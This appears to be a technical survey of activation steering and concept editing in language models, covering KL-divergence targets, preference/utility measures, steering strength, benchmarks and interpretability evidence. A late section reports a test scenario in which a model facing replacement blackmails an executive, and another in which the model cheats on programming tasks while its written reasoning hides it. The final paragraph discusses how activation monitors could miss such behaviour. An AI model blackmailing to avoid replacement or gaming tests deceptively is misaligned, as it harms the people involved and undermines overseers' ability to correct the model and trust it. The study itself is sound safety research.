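Let p(x) be the original model's probability of writing text x, and p(a|x) the probability that x has attribute a. The probability of both together is p(x)p(a|x), and also p(a)p(x|a). Setting these equal and dividing by p(a), which is the same for every text, gives

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) p(a|x)

The first factor is higher for fluent text, and the second is higher for text with the attribute. *Truth Forest* (2023) describes PPLM as an attempt to sample from this distribution. The same rule can be applied one token at a time by adding log p(a | text so far plus the token) to each token's logit.

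Khalifa and colleagues reach a similar target by another route. Among all distributions over texts that meet a constraint, they choose the one closest to the original model. They measure closeness by the KL divergence,

D(q, p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

If every text must have the attribute, the solution removes the texts without it and rescales the rest. This matches the Bayes formula when the classifier is always certain. If only a certain share of texts must have the attribute, the solution is

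q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(λb(x))

where b(x) is 1 for texts with the attribute and 0 for others, and λ is set to produce the required share.

For example, suppose a model can complete "You feel" in only four ways:

| Completion | Original | Always angry | Angry half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 0.50 | 0 | 0.3125 |
| Calm | 0.30 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Furious | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Irritated | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

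The last column corresponds to e^λ = 4. Here λ is an ideal edit strength, because each increase of 1 raises the log-odds of an angry completion by exactly 1. A perfect edit of this kind changes how often the model expresses anger but not the relative probabilities of angry completions, so "furious" stays three times as likely as "irritated" at every strength.

Now take an edited model π that always writes "furious". It meets the constraint of the third column, but its divergence from the original is log(1/0.15) = 1.90. Khalifa and colleagues use an identity that splits this number for any model that meets the constraint:

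D(π, p) = D(π, q) + D(q, p)

1.90 = 0.29 + 1.61

Any method that always produces anger must depart from the original by at least 1.61. The other 0.29 is avoidable damage, in this case a loss of variety.

This lets us compare any two editing methods, whether they change a neuron, a vector or a whole matrix. The target q depends only on the original model and the attribute, and the divergence depends only on q and the probabilities that each edited model gives to texts. For edits that only partly meet the constraint, Khalifa and colleagues measure D(q, π), which is large when the edited model rarely writes texts that are common under the target.

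They tested this on GPT-2 with 17 constraints, such as mentioning Paris or sounding very positive. Their method, which fine-tunes the model towards q, came closer to the target than three methods based on rewards. A model trained with one of those three, which included a penalty for moving away from the original model, produced the same "very positive" sentence 4,418 times in 10,000. A judge who reads one answer at a time can't notice this repetition. Their method still fell short of some targets. For example, it raised the share of biographies about women from about 7% to 36%, when the target was 50%.

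None of the side-by-side tests of concept editing described earlier measures divergence from such a target. One obstacle is that the target depends on a classifier for the attribute, so the classifier's mistakes affect the target too. Another is that estimating the target for a rare attribute can take a great many samples. GPT-2, for example, used the word "amusing" in about 6 of every 100,000 texts.

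### Preference and utility from two answers

Xu and colleagues, whose formula covers both weight edits and steering, use a cheaper measure. For each question they take two prepared answers, Aₚ with the concept and Aₙ without it. They assume that the probability of each is the product of a utility shared by both answers and a preference for one of them:

P(Aₚ) = P(u) P(p)

P(Aₙ) = P(u) P(n), with P(p) + P(n) = 1

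Dividing the first line by the second cancels the utility. Adding the lines cancels the preferences, because they sum to 1. This gives

preference log-odds = log(P(Aₚ)/P(Aₙ))

utility log-odds = log(P(u)/(1 − P(u))), with P(u) = P(Aₚ) + P(Aₙ)

Suppose an edit raises the probability of the angry answer from 0.02 to 0.06 and lowers the probability of the calm answer from 0.08 to 0.01. Preference rises from log(0.02/0.08) = −1.39 to log(0.06/0.01) = 1.79. The sum of the two probabilities falls from 0.10 to 0.07, so utility falls from −2.20 to −2.59.

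The measure is quick because it needs no generated text or judge. But it counts every text except the two prepared answers as a failure. The next table adds possible probabilities for the other texts.

| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared angry answer | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Prepared calm answer | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Other good angry answers | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Other good calm answers | 0.70 | 0.05 |
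| Nonsense | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The share of good answers rose from 90% to 92%, but measured utility fell. The edit moved probability to angry answers that were not among the prepared ones.

The assumption that preference and utility are independent causes a different problem, because no result could show that it is false. The two equations have a solution whatever the two probabilities are. If an edit damages only the model's ability to write angry prose, P(Aₚ) falls without a fall in P(Aₙ). The formula then gives a lower preference for anger, although the model's preference may be unchanged.

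An answer of 100 tokens has a tiny probability even if each token is likely, so Xu and colleagues sometimes use the average loss per token instead. The resulting numbers are not probabilities of whole answers, and two of them can add up to more than 1, which makes the utility log-odds undefined. Also, when researchers score a token in a prepared answer, they give the model the correct tokens before it, so the score can't show whether an edited model would go wrong after its own first sentence.

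SPLIT, the training objective from the same paper, follows directly from these measures, because the gap between its two losses, Lₙ − Lₚ, is the preference log-odds. Until the preference reaches the margin θ, the objective is equivalent to minimising

(λ₁ + γ)Lₚ + (λ₂ − γ)Lₙ

If γ is larger than λ₂, training at first makes the answer without the concept less likely. Once the preference passes the margin, the loss is only λ₁Lₚ + λ₂Lₙ, which is ordinary training on both answers. Whether SPLIT protects utility therefore depends on the weights. Its good *AxBench* scores are useful separate evidence, because a judge rated text that the edited models wrote.

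### What happens as the edit gets stronger

Xu and colleagues measured both log-odds over a range of strengths m, for weight edits, LoRA and steering vectors in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The questions concerned psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten *AxBench* concepts. The curves had similar shapes for all three methods. Preference rose almost linearly at small strengths, then flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength, fell as the edit grew stronger in either direction, and then levelled off.

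They explain this by supposing that training leaves the model's activity in a limited region, and that later layers process activity outside it unreliably. An edit moves the activity along a straight line, which eventually leaves the region. They describe the decline in reliability with a function D(m) and fit

preference = (αm + β)D(m) + b

utility = β′D(m) + b′

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−k)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the line passes closest to the region, and L and k set how quickly reliability falls. A simple case, with α = 1, β′ = 3, L = 1, k = ½ and the other constants at zero, reproduces both shapes:

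| Strength | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Utility | 3 | 2.68 | 2.12 | 1.34 | 0.30 |

The formulas fit closely, with R² (the share of a curve's variation that the formula reproduces) above 0.95 in most cases. But m₀, L and k take separate values for positive and negative strengths, so the preference formula has up to nine free parameters, and many formulas with that many could follow a smooth curve this closely. Xu and colleagues also write separate decay functions for preference and utility. If both have the same cause, a decay function fitted to utility should predict where preference flattens. Checking that prediction would be a much stronger test than a close fit.

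They also tested how well each curve predicted results on new questions, by fitting it to the training questions and applying it to the test questions. For preference on *AxBench*, R² was between 0.65 and 0.80 for steering vectors, between −0.56 and 0.74 for LoRA, and between −12.03 and −1.16 for whole-matrix edits. A negative R² means the curve did worse than predicting the same average at every strength. Utility was easier to predict, except for whole-matrix edits on Qwen.

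When the preference formula was fitted directly to the test questions, it again reached at least 0.93 on *AxBench*, so its general shape carries over to them but its constants don't. Overfitting is a likely reason, because the edits had been trained on the same answers used to fit the curves, and a matrix with millions of entries can memorise answers much more easily than a single vector.

### Does the activity really leave a familiar region?

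Preference could also flatten simply because the model normalises the residual stream, rescaling the vector to a standard size, before computing the logits. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that, as a steering vector gets longer, the logits approach those that the normalised steering vector would produce alone. Past a certain point, extra strength and the prompt both have almost no effect on the output.

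For an edit made just before the final normalisation, the arithmetic is short. Let h be the stream and v the steering vector, perpendicular and both of length 1. Adding sv makes the length √(1 + s²), and normalisation divides by it. The log-odds between two tokens are therefore proportional to

(αs + β)/√(1 + s²)

This is Xu and colleagues' preference formula with k = ½ and L = 1, the case in the table above. If h and v have other lengths or aren't perpendicular, only the constants change. Normalisation alone produces the same curve, so a good fit to the formula can't show that activity left a familiar region.

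Both effects may occur in real models. MANCE, an erasure method that keeps edited activity close to its natural neighbours, preserved other concepts well, which suggests that the region matters. A cleaner test would compare two edits of equal length, one along directions in which ordinary activity varies and one across them. Normalisation affects both about equally, so it could not explain a large difference in utility.

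*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* also predicts that a small edit raises the average loss in proportion to the square of its strength, so halving the strength cuts the increase to a quarter. The prediction is for a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. Measurements on a million tokens of web text showed the same U-shaped curve near zero strength, followed by a plateau.

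The paper's conclusion that steering always harms overall performance applies to average prediction of ordinary text. A small edit can help on a particular task even if it makes the model slightly worse at predicting text in general. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* found that weak steering improved some unrelated test scores, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the gains. Xu and colleagues also found that, in some cases, utility peaked at a steering strength slightly away from zero.

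### Prompts and vectors as shifts in belief

The straight part of the preference curve has stronger support than the rest. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model as holding a degree of belief that it should act out a concept. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a belief are the sum of its prior log-odds and the evidence. They propose that steering shifts the prior and that examples in the prompt add evidence:

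log-odds = am + b + γNᵏ

Here m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The exponent k is below 1, so each additional example adds less than the one before.

The researchers tested this on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two kinds of moral nihilism. Each had 1,000 statements that the model could endorse or reject with "Yes" or "No". The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that matched the persona, and the researchers added a difference-in-means vector at various strengths. They fitted the four constants for Llama-3.1-8B using some of the strengths and predicted the model's average behaviour at the others. The predictions correlated with the results at r = 0.98.

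The formula also predicts how many examples are needed for the persona's answer to become the more likely one. If a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and k = ½, the model switches at 16 examples without steering, at 9 with a strength of 1, and at 4 with a strength of 2. With 9 examples in the prompt, increasing the strength from 0 to 2 raises the probability of the persona's answer from 27% to 73%. Across the real personas, predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.97. This matters for safety because a modest vector and a modest prompt can together change a model's behaviour abruptly, even when neither would alone.

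This is better evidence than a nine-parameter fit to known points because it uses four constants and predicts results at unseen steering strengths. It supports the claim that the two effects add together, but it doesn't establish that steering changes a prior, since a constant shift in log-odds could equally come from one more fixed piece of evidence.

The straight line held only between strengths of about −1 and 1. Beyond that it tapered off, and very strong steering broke the pattern. Steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini. Because every answer was "Yes" or "No", the experiment couldn't detect a loss of coherence, which is the main drawback of a strong edit in longer text.

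### Adjusting the strength by feedback

If the right strength depends on the prompt, an editor could measure the result and correct it while the model runs. Control theory is the study of such corrections. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) survey prompting, model editing and steering as control problems in *When control meets large language models*. They treat the model as a system whose state changes over time, and ask whether inputs can bring it to a desired state and whether its outputs stay within bounds.

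*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) shows that several common steering methods are forms of proportional control, in which the correction is a fixed multiple of the current error. Such a controller can leave a permanent error if something keeps disturbing the system. Suppose each layer adds 1 to the error and each correction removes half of the existing error. The error then settles at 2, where the correction of 1 exactly cancels the disturbance. The paper proposes a PID controller, which has long been standard in engineering. It adds a term for the accumulated error, which keeps growing until the error is gone, and a term for how fast the error is changing, which reduces overshoot.

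This approach measures error as the distance between activity vectors, so removing the error guarantees the intended activity but not good text. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the same kind of controller over time in models that direct robots. It still had to cap the strength at 20, because stronger interventions made the robots worse at their tasks. Feedback can find a suitable strength for each moment, but it doesn't remove the trade-off between controlling the concept and preserving the model's other behavior.

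*GenCtrl* (2026) estimates which outputs a model can be made to produce. Generative models are too complex for anyone to derive this set of reachable outputs mathematically, so the method samples many starting points and inputs, records the outputs, and bounds the error of the estimate. Because it works from outputs, it could in principle compare a prompt with a vector. But a reachable output may still be rare, or reachable only by weakening the model's other abilities.

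### Do the results hold in realistic tasks?

Recent benchmarks measure utility by whether the model can still do other things. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* tests 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models and plots concept expression against the average of eleven kinds of damage, including losses in knowledge, mathematics and safety, so it compares whole curves instead of one chosen strength per method. No steering method expressed the concept more than prompting did without causing more damage. On the 9B model, the all-layer edit from *Steer Like the LLM*, which had beaten prompting on *AxBench*, raised concept expression by 1.30 points out of 2 with an average damage of 0.12. The average weights all eleven kinds of damage equally, so a user who cares about only a few of them might rank the methods differently.

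The same benchmark also tested edits trained on English text with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the 2B model, difference in means raised concept expression by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages. But the loss in relevance to the user's instruction grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, which a test of concept expression alone would have missed.

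*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vectors can replace instructions such as "answer in lowercase". Each vector was computed from prompts with and without the instruction, then applied to new questions that didn't include it. A program checked whether the answer obeyed the instruction, and a judge checked whether it was still coherent and relevant. Across three models, prompting succeeded on 89.9 to 95.6% of questions, while the best internal edit for each model succeeded on 28.0 to 39.3%. On the instruction to end with the exact words "Hope this helps!", every internal edit scored zero. A vector added equally at every token is poorly suited to a request about only the last sentence. The comparison didn't include LoRA or vectors trained with objectives such as RePS, which might have done better.

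Loss of utility is easy to see on tasks with right answers. When Cai and colleagues tried to shorten Llama-3.1-8B's mathematical reasoning, editing along a linear probe's direction cut the length by 22.8% but lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%. A prompt cut the length by 29.6% and left accuracy at 47.2%. In multi-turn conversations that required tools, however, the best internal edit did slightly better than prompting on all three models, although no method succeeded more than 10.5% of the time.

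In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that control through steering often got worse as requests became more specific. They tested language features, sentiment and personality, dividing each request into what to express, how to express it and which concrete form it should take.

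## Does a successful edit show how the model represents a concept?

A steering vector that makes text angrier is not necessarily the model's representation of anger, although researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models work inside, often use edits as evidence for such conclusions. A successful edit supports only the claim that changing some part of the model's activity changes the output. This is easy to confuse with two other claims, that the concept can be read from that part and that the model itself relies on that part when it handles the concept.

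A toy model shows the difference between them. Suppose the activity consists of three numbers, a, b and c. Both a and b are 1 on angry texts and 0 on other texts, while c is always 0. Later layers compute the anger of the output as a + c.

| Number | Can a classifier read anger from it? | Does changing it change the output? | Does the model rely on it for anger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | Yes | Yes |
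| b | Yes | No | No |
| c | No | Yes | No |

To support the claim about reading, a researcher needs a classifier that works on new texts and does better than one that sees only the words. Supporting the claim about control requires an edit that changes the output more than other edits of the same size do.

Testing whether the model relies on a value takes a different experiment, because adding to c makes the output angrier even though c plays no part in ordinary anger. The researcher has to replace values that the model computes by itself. Copying a from a calm text into the run on an angry text lowers the output's anger from 1 to 0, while copying b or c changes nothing. This test can still miss a value that the model relies on. If later layers used the larger of a and a backup copy of a, replacing only one of them would have no effect, even though the model relied on both.

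### How much can a reader get from words alone?

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of the evidence for internal representations can be reproduced without a language model. The test replaces the model's activity with static word vectors. Each word has one fixed vector, based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. A story's vector is the average of its words' vectors, so word order is lost.

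The emotion stories came from a replication of the study by Sofroniew and colleagues, whose own stories were not public. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote them and, as in the original study, was instructed never to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. The averaged word vectors distinguished each of 12 emotions from the others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on topics held out from training. AUC is the probability that a story with the emotion scores higher than one without it. Stories about grief share vocabulary even if "grief" never appears, so avoiding the word doesn't rule out a simple explanation based on vocabulary.

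Language models still did better on several of Barenholtz's tests, sometimes by a lot, and the paper doesn't address experiments that intervene on a model. Its result therefore sets a minimum standard for claims about reading, but doesn't show that emotion vectors in language models are only word associations.

A feature that detects a concept also doesn't necessarily control it. The "input features" in the *AxBench* comparisons resemble b because they responded to a concept but barely steered the text when amplified.

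### Does knowing where a fact is stored help to edit it?

The developers of the fact editor ROME chose which layer to edit with a method called causal tracing. It runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" normally, then again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle". In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then copies activity from a few adjacent layers of the normal run into the noisy run and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

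tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy)

If copying raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5. A large effect means the copied activity carries information about the fact. Averaged over many facts, the effect was largest in fairly early feed-forward layers. ROME edits layer 6 of the model GPT-J by default.

Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing also works for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that many appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers. If an edit works best where the model stores the fact, its success should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect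 raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. Much of the effect of layer choice probably comes from the failures at the last layer.

But the researchers also tried three other editing procedures and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these conditions, layer choice explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. Tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. It added the most in an artificial task where the edited model had to recover the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses.

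Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what others contributed. If so, tracing shows where the information travels, which may not be where an edit is effective. The experiments covered only short factual prompts in two older models, the larger with 6 billion parameters, so they don't establish whether the same is true of concepts or of current models.

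A later paper, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), argues that an edit's location affects how robust it is. The paper distinguishes the parts of a model that look up a fact and add it to the residual stream from the parts that extract the fact to produce the answer. Causal tracing and a related method tended to select the extraction parts, and the paper argues that edits there are less robust because the lookup parts still supply the old fact. If so, finding the right location could be valuable even when edits elsewhere would pass an immediate test. However, the paper relies on its own account of the lookup parts to measure which weights each method selects, so that measurement can't confirm the account.

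### Random attention heads can work as well as chosen ones

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness, which is closer to a concept than a single fact is. They first repeated an earlier steering experiment on Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention layers. The earlier method trains a classifier on each head to tell true answers from false ones, picks the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers, and adds to each a difference-in-means vector computed from true and false answers.

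The results at first seemed to locate truthfulness in those heads. Steering them improved the answers much more than steering random sets of 16 heads did (16 sets, p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). The score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, so a model couldn't do well by refusing to answer.

However, this comparison favours the chosen heads. The same activity that makes a head's classifier accurate also supplies its steering vector, and a head with a poor classifier may get a noisy vector. To compare locations fairly, Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit at each one. They trained a rank-one weight change to prefer true answers over false ones, and allowed it to add vectors only through the selected heads:

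Δh = (a·o) Σ Wⱼbⱼ

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer, and the matrix Wⱼ maps head j's output into the residual stream. Training fits a, which determines the edit's strength from o, and a vector bⱼ for each selected head.

With these better edits, the 16 chosen heads and many of the random sets did about as well as training without any restriction on the heads. Wang and Veitch then tested 24 single heads picked at random. Five were as effective, although none of the five had an accurate classifier. That proportion would correspond to about 200 heads in the whole model, but the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 42%.

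The experiment shows convincingly that a successful edit at the chosen heads is not evidence that truthfulness is located there. The experiment is weaker evidence that truthfulness has no particular location. The formula restricts which heads the edit changes but not which information it uses, since *a* can draw on every head in the same layer. An edit at a random head could therefore succeed by using information from the other heads in that layer to set the strength of the correction. Location also made some difference, since 19 of the 24 single heads didn't match the best result.

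The chosen heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. The heads may matter more for how the model ranks fixed answers than for the text it writes. Wang and Veitch caution that this isn't rigorous evidence of location either, and note earlier work in which an edit acted through a dormant pathway, like c in the toy model.

### Can two different vectors have the same effect?

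Even at a fixed location, the direction of a successful vector may not be unique. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical argument for this. Let v be a steering vector, s its strength and J(x) the matrix of slopes that relate small changes in the activity to changes in the logits on prompt x. For a small edit,

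logits with steering ≈ logits without steering + s J(x)v

If J(x)v₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v. To first order, later layers therefore respond the same way to v and v + v₀. According to the proposition, every steering vector has infinitely many such equivalents, which point in different directions. No test of the model's outputs could then show which of them represents the concept.

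The algebra is correct, but it requires an ignored direction, meaning a nonzero vector that J sends to zero. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, and one column for each entry of the residual stream, typically a few thousand. A matrix with more rows than columns may have no such vector, and the paper's stated assumptions don't guarantee that J has one. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that only some directions have much influence in practice. But then the other directions have small effects instead of none, and a long enough vector along one of them would still change the output.

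The ignored directions can also vary from prompt to prompt, whereas a steering vector is the same for every prompt. For example, the last normalisation before the logits discards the length of the stream, so changing the stream along its own direction has no effect. If the stream is (3, 4), the ignored direction is (3, 4). On another prompt, where the stream is (4, −3), adding (3, 4) turns it by 45 degrees. A fixed v₀ would have to be an ignored direction on every prompt and at every token, and the proof doesn't show that such a vector exists.

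To estimate the size of the ignored space, the paper records activity on 200 prompts, counts the directions in which it varies noticeably, and treats the rest as ignored. It finds 57 to 63 varying directions in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B. But 200 prompts can't reveal variation in more than 200 directions, so this method would count at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 directions as ignored whatever the model does. More importantly, a direction that doesn't vary can still affect the output. In the toy model, c never varies, yet changing it changes how angry the text is. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the directions that don't vary are the ones that don't affect the output.

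### What the perturbation tests measured

The main experiment covers five traits, such as formality and sentiment, in both models. The researchers steered with a difference-in-means vector v, then with v plus a random perpendicular vector, and used classifiers to score the generated texts for the trait. They compared the scores with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait and 100 test prompts, d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

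Two independent sets of 100 scores with no true difference would give an average of about 0.11, ignoring signs, so the random vectors had almost no detectable effect on the traits. That could be because later layers are insensitive to them, or because they were too small. Each had length 1, but the paper doesn't report the length of v. If v has length 10, adding a random vector turns it by only about 6 degrees, and we wouldn't expect the text to change. The lack of effect would be much more interesting if v has length 1, because the addition would then turn it by about 45 degrees.

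An appendix repeats the test with perpendicular vectors of the same length as v and measures how much the next-token logits change. Some of the results follow.

| Model and trait | Distance moved by adding v | Further distance moved by adding the perpendicular vector | Distance between the results of v and a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 144.3 |
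| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 |

Across all ten combinations of model and trait, the perpendicular vector moved the logits by 54 to 105% as much as steering did, so these directions clearly affect what later layers compute.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that each number in the third column is smaller than its counterpart in the fourth, with ratios from 0.47 to 0.73. Simple geometry predicts this. If v moves the logits by a distance A, and a random vector moves them by B in an unrelated direction, the two results lie √(A² + B²) apart, which is more than B. For Llama's formality vector, the formula gives 135, and the measured distance is 136.6. When A and B are equal, the ratio is 0.71, close to most of Qwen's ratios.

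Another test compares v with the direction along which the activity varies most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, an angle of about 123 degrees, yet the sentiment scores of the texts steered with each differed by a Cohen's d of only 0.19. The researchers take this as striking evidence of equivalence. Two such vectors could in principle have the same effect, but the scores would also be close if neither vector changed sentiment much. Comparing each set of texts with unsteered text would distinguish these explanations, but the paper shows that baseline only for v, in a plot.

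One set of results counts against equivalence. When the researchers tested whether equivalence holds after a change of topic or genre, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but Cohen's d is divided by the spread of the scores, so extra noise should normally make it smaller.

The experiments therefore don't establish the proposition for real models, but a weaker version of it is sound. A trait score is a single number, and many vectors can change one number by the same amount. If adding a vector v raises the score by β·v, with β = (1, 1), then (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all raise it by 2, though their other effects may differ. A researcher who measures only formality therefore can't tell which vector the model uses for it. Measuring more of the output narrows the choice, as measuring the logits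 did here.

### The evidence from emotion vectors

The strongest evidence that a steering vector can match something the model uses combines reading, control and the unedited model's behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues collected all three kinds for their emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To test reading, they applied the vectors to a large set of documents and to prompts in which only a number changed. In one prompt, a user says they took some Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, activity just before the model's answer increased along the "afraid" vector and fell along the "calm" vector. Since the surrounding words stayed the same, the shared vocabulary that Barenholtz describes does not easily explain this result.

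The researchers then studied a test scenario in which the model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that it will be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Activity along the "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned about how little time remained and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time without steering. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Adding "desperate" also made the model cheat more on programming tasks it couldn't solve honestly, while adding "calm" made it cheat less.

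These opposite effects are a useful control, because general damage from a large edit would be unlikely to raise the blackmail rate with one vector and lower it with the other. Vectors for negative emotions also don't always make the model behave worse, since reducing "nervous" increased blackmail. Adding a moderate amount of "anger" increased it too, but at high strength the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

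This comes closer to evidence of reliance than a steering experiment alone, because the same vector is active when the behaviour occurs naturally and changes the behaviour when researchers add it. But adding the vector only shows the effect of more desperation, not how much of the original 22% depends on the activity already there. To measure that, researchers would need to replace the existing activity with its value from a similar but less desperate scenario.

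The vector's meaning is also less certain than its label suggests. It was active both when the model read other people's desperate emails and when it chose blackmail. Adding the vector might make the model treat its situation as more urgent or write as a desperate character would. Either effect could raise the rate of blackmail.

Some of the changes in behaviour came with no sign of emotion in the text. When the edit increased "desperate" activity, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. A judge who scored only how desperate the text sounded would have concluded that the edit had failed.

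### Persona vectors and better controls

Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares them with two controls of equal size at five stages in the training of the open model OLMo-3. The controls are a random direction and a vector computed in the usual way after shuffling the labels of the example texts. The real vectors changed the traits 3 to 10 times as much as the controls. For sycophancy, the real vector raised the score by up to 42.5 points, while the controls lowered it in eight of ten cases.

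The shuffled vector is a useful control because it comes from the same texts. If it had also worked, the effect might have come from the texts in general rather than from the trait. Random directions are a weaker control because, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1.6% of its length along any given direction. Comparing the trait vector with vectors for other traits would be a stricter test.

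These results fit the better-founded part of the non-identifiability argument. Random vectors hardly change the trait, whether researchers add them alone or with a real vector, but they can change the logits considerably.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) scales each vector to a set fraction of the typical length of the residual stream and gives its random control directions exactly the same injected length. Differences between the effects of the vector and the controls therefore can't come from length.

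The choice of measurement matters as much as the controls. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measures a persona vector's effect by a language model's rating, by the activity along the vector, and by choices such as how much money the model shares in an economic game. The activity is the weakest evidence of the three. Adding βv to the activity h changes the reading along v from h·v to

(h + βv)·v = h·v + β‖v‖²

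so the reading rises at that layer even if later layers ignore the edit completely. A change in the money shared can't come about that way.

Activity readings are also hard to compare between models. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering towards "happy" at similar strengths raised the reading by 16 in Llama-3.2-3B and by 7,591 in Gemma-3-1B. The paper attributes much of the difference to how unevenly each model's activity is spread over directions, not to how strongly the model represents happiness.

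Human judgement avoids these problems, but evidence that an edit controls the output still isn't evidence that the model relies on the edited direction. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three raters, who didn't know which text was which, all agreed that moving activity between joy and anger changed the tone as intended. The joyful texts were fluent, but the angry ones were mostly garbled profanity. The paper concludes that the direction takes part in the model's own production of emotion. The ratings support the claim that the edit controls tone, but an edit that makes text incoherent is poor evidence about how the model normally writes an angry sentence.

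### What editing and interpretability offer each other

Interpretability can suggest a few places to try an edit. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues steer models with a matrix called a conceptor, which keeps some fraction of each direction. They found that the average of these fractions often predicts how well a classifier can read a concept at each layer. The correlation between this average and the classifier's accuracy reached 0.96, and computing the average took under 30 seconds. The prediction failed for clinical depression in two of three models, where the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. An editor would still have to test the suggested layers, as the results on causal tracing show, because the average predicts how well a concept can be read and not how well it can be controlled.

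Knowing the directions of several concepts can also help predict side effects. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.6, adding one unit of either also moves the activity 0.6 units along the other. *PERSONA* (2026) tested a similar case with vectors for the traits "nervous" and "careless", whose correlation was 0.601. Steering towards nervousness also made the model more careless, though the effect was smaller. An editor who sees this overlap in advance can measure both traits or choose a vector that avoids the overlap.

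Researchers can sometimes predict an edit's effects well without knowing how the model represents the concept. For example, the belief formula from Bigelow and colleagues predicted behaviour accurately without specifying which parts of the network carry the belief.

Editing can help researchers reject explanations of how a model represents a concept. If a direction predicts anger accurately but changing it by a reasonable amount has no effect, as with b in the toy model, the model probably doesn't rely on that direction alone. A successful edit is weaker evidence, because it may work through a part the model doesn't normally use, or work equally well in many places.

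This difference matters for monitoring. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest watching emotion vectors such as "desperate" for early warning of bad behaviour. Their steering results show that this activity can cause such behaviour, but a monitor is reliable only if the behaviour is also rare when the activity is low. Wang and Veitch's results with random heads show why this must be tested separately. If many parts of a model can produce the same change, a monitor that watches only one of them can miss the change.
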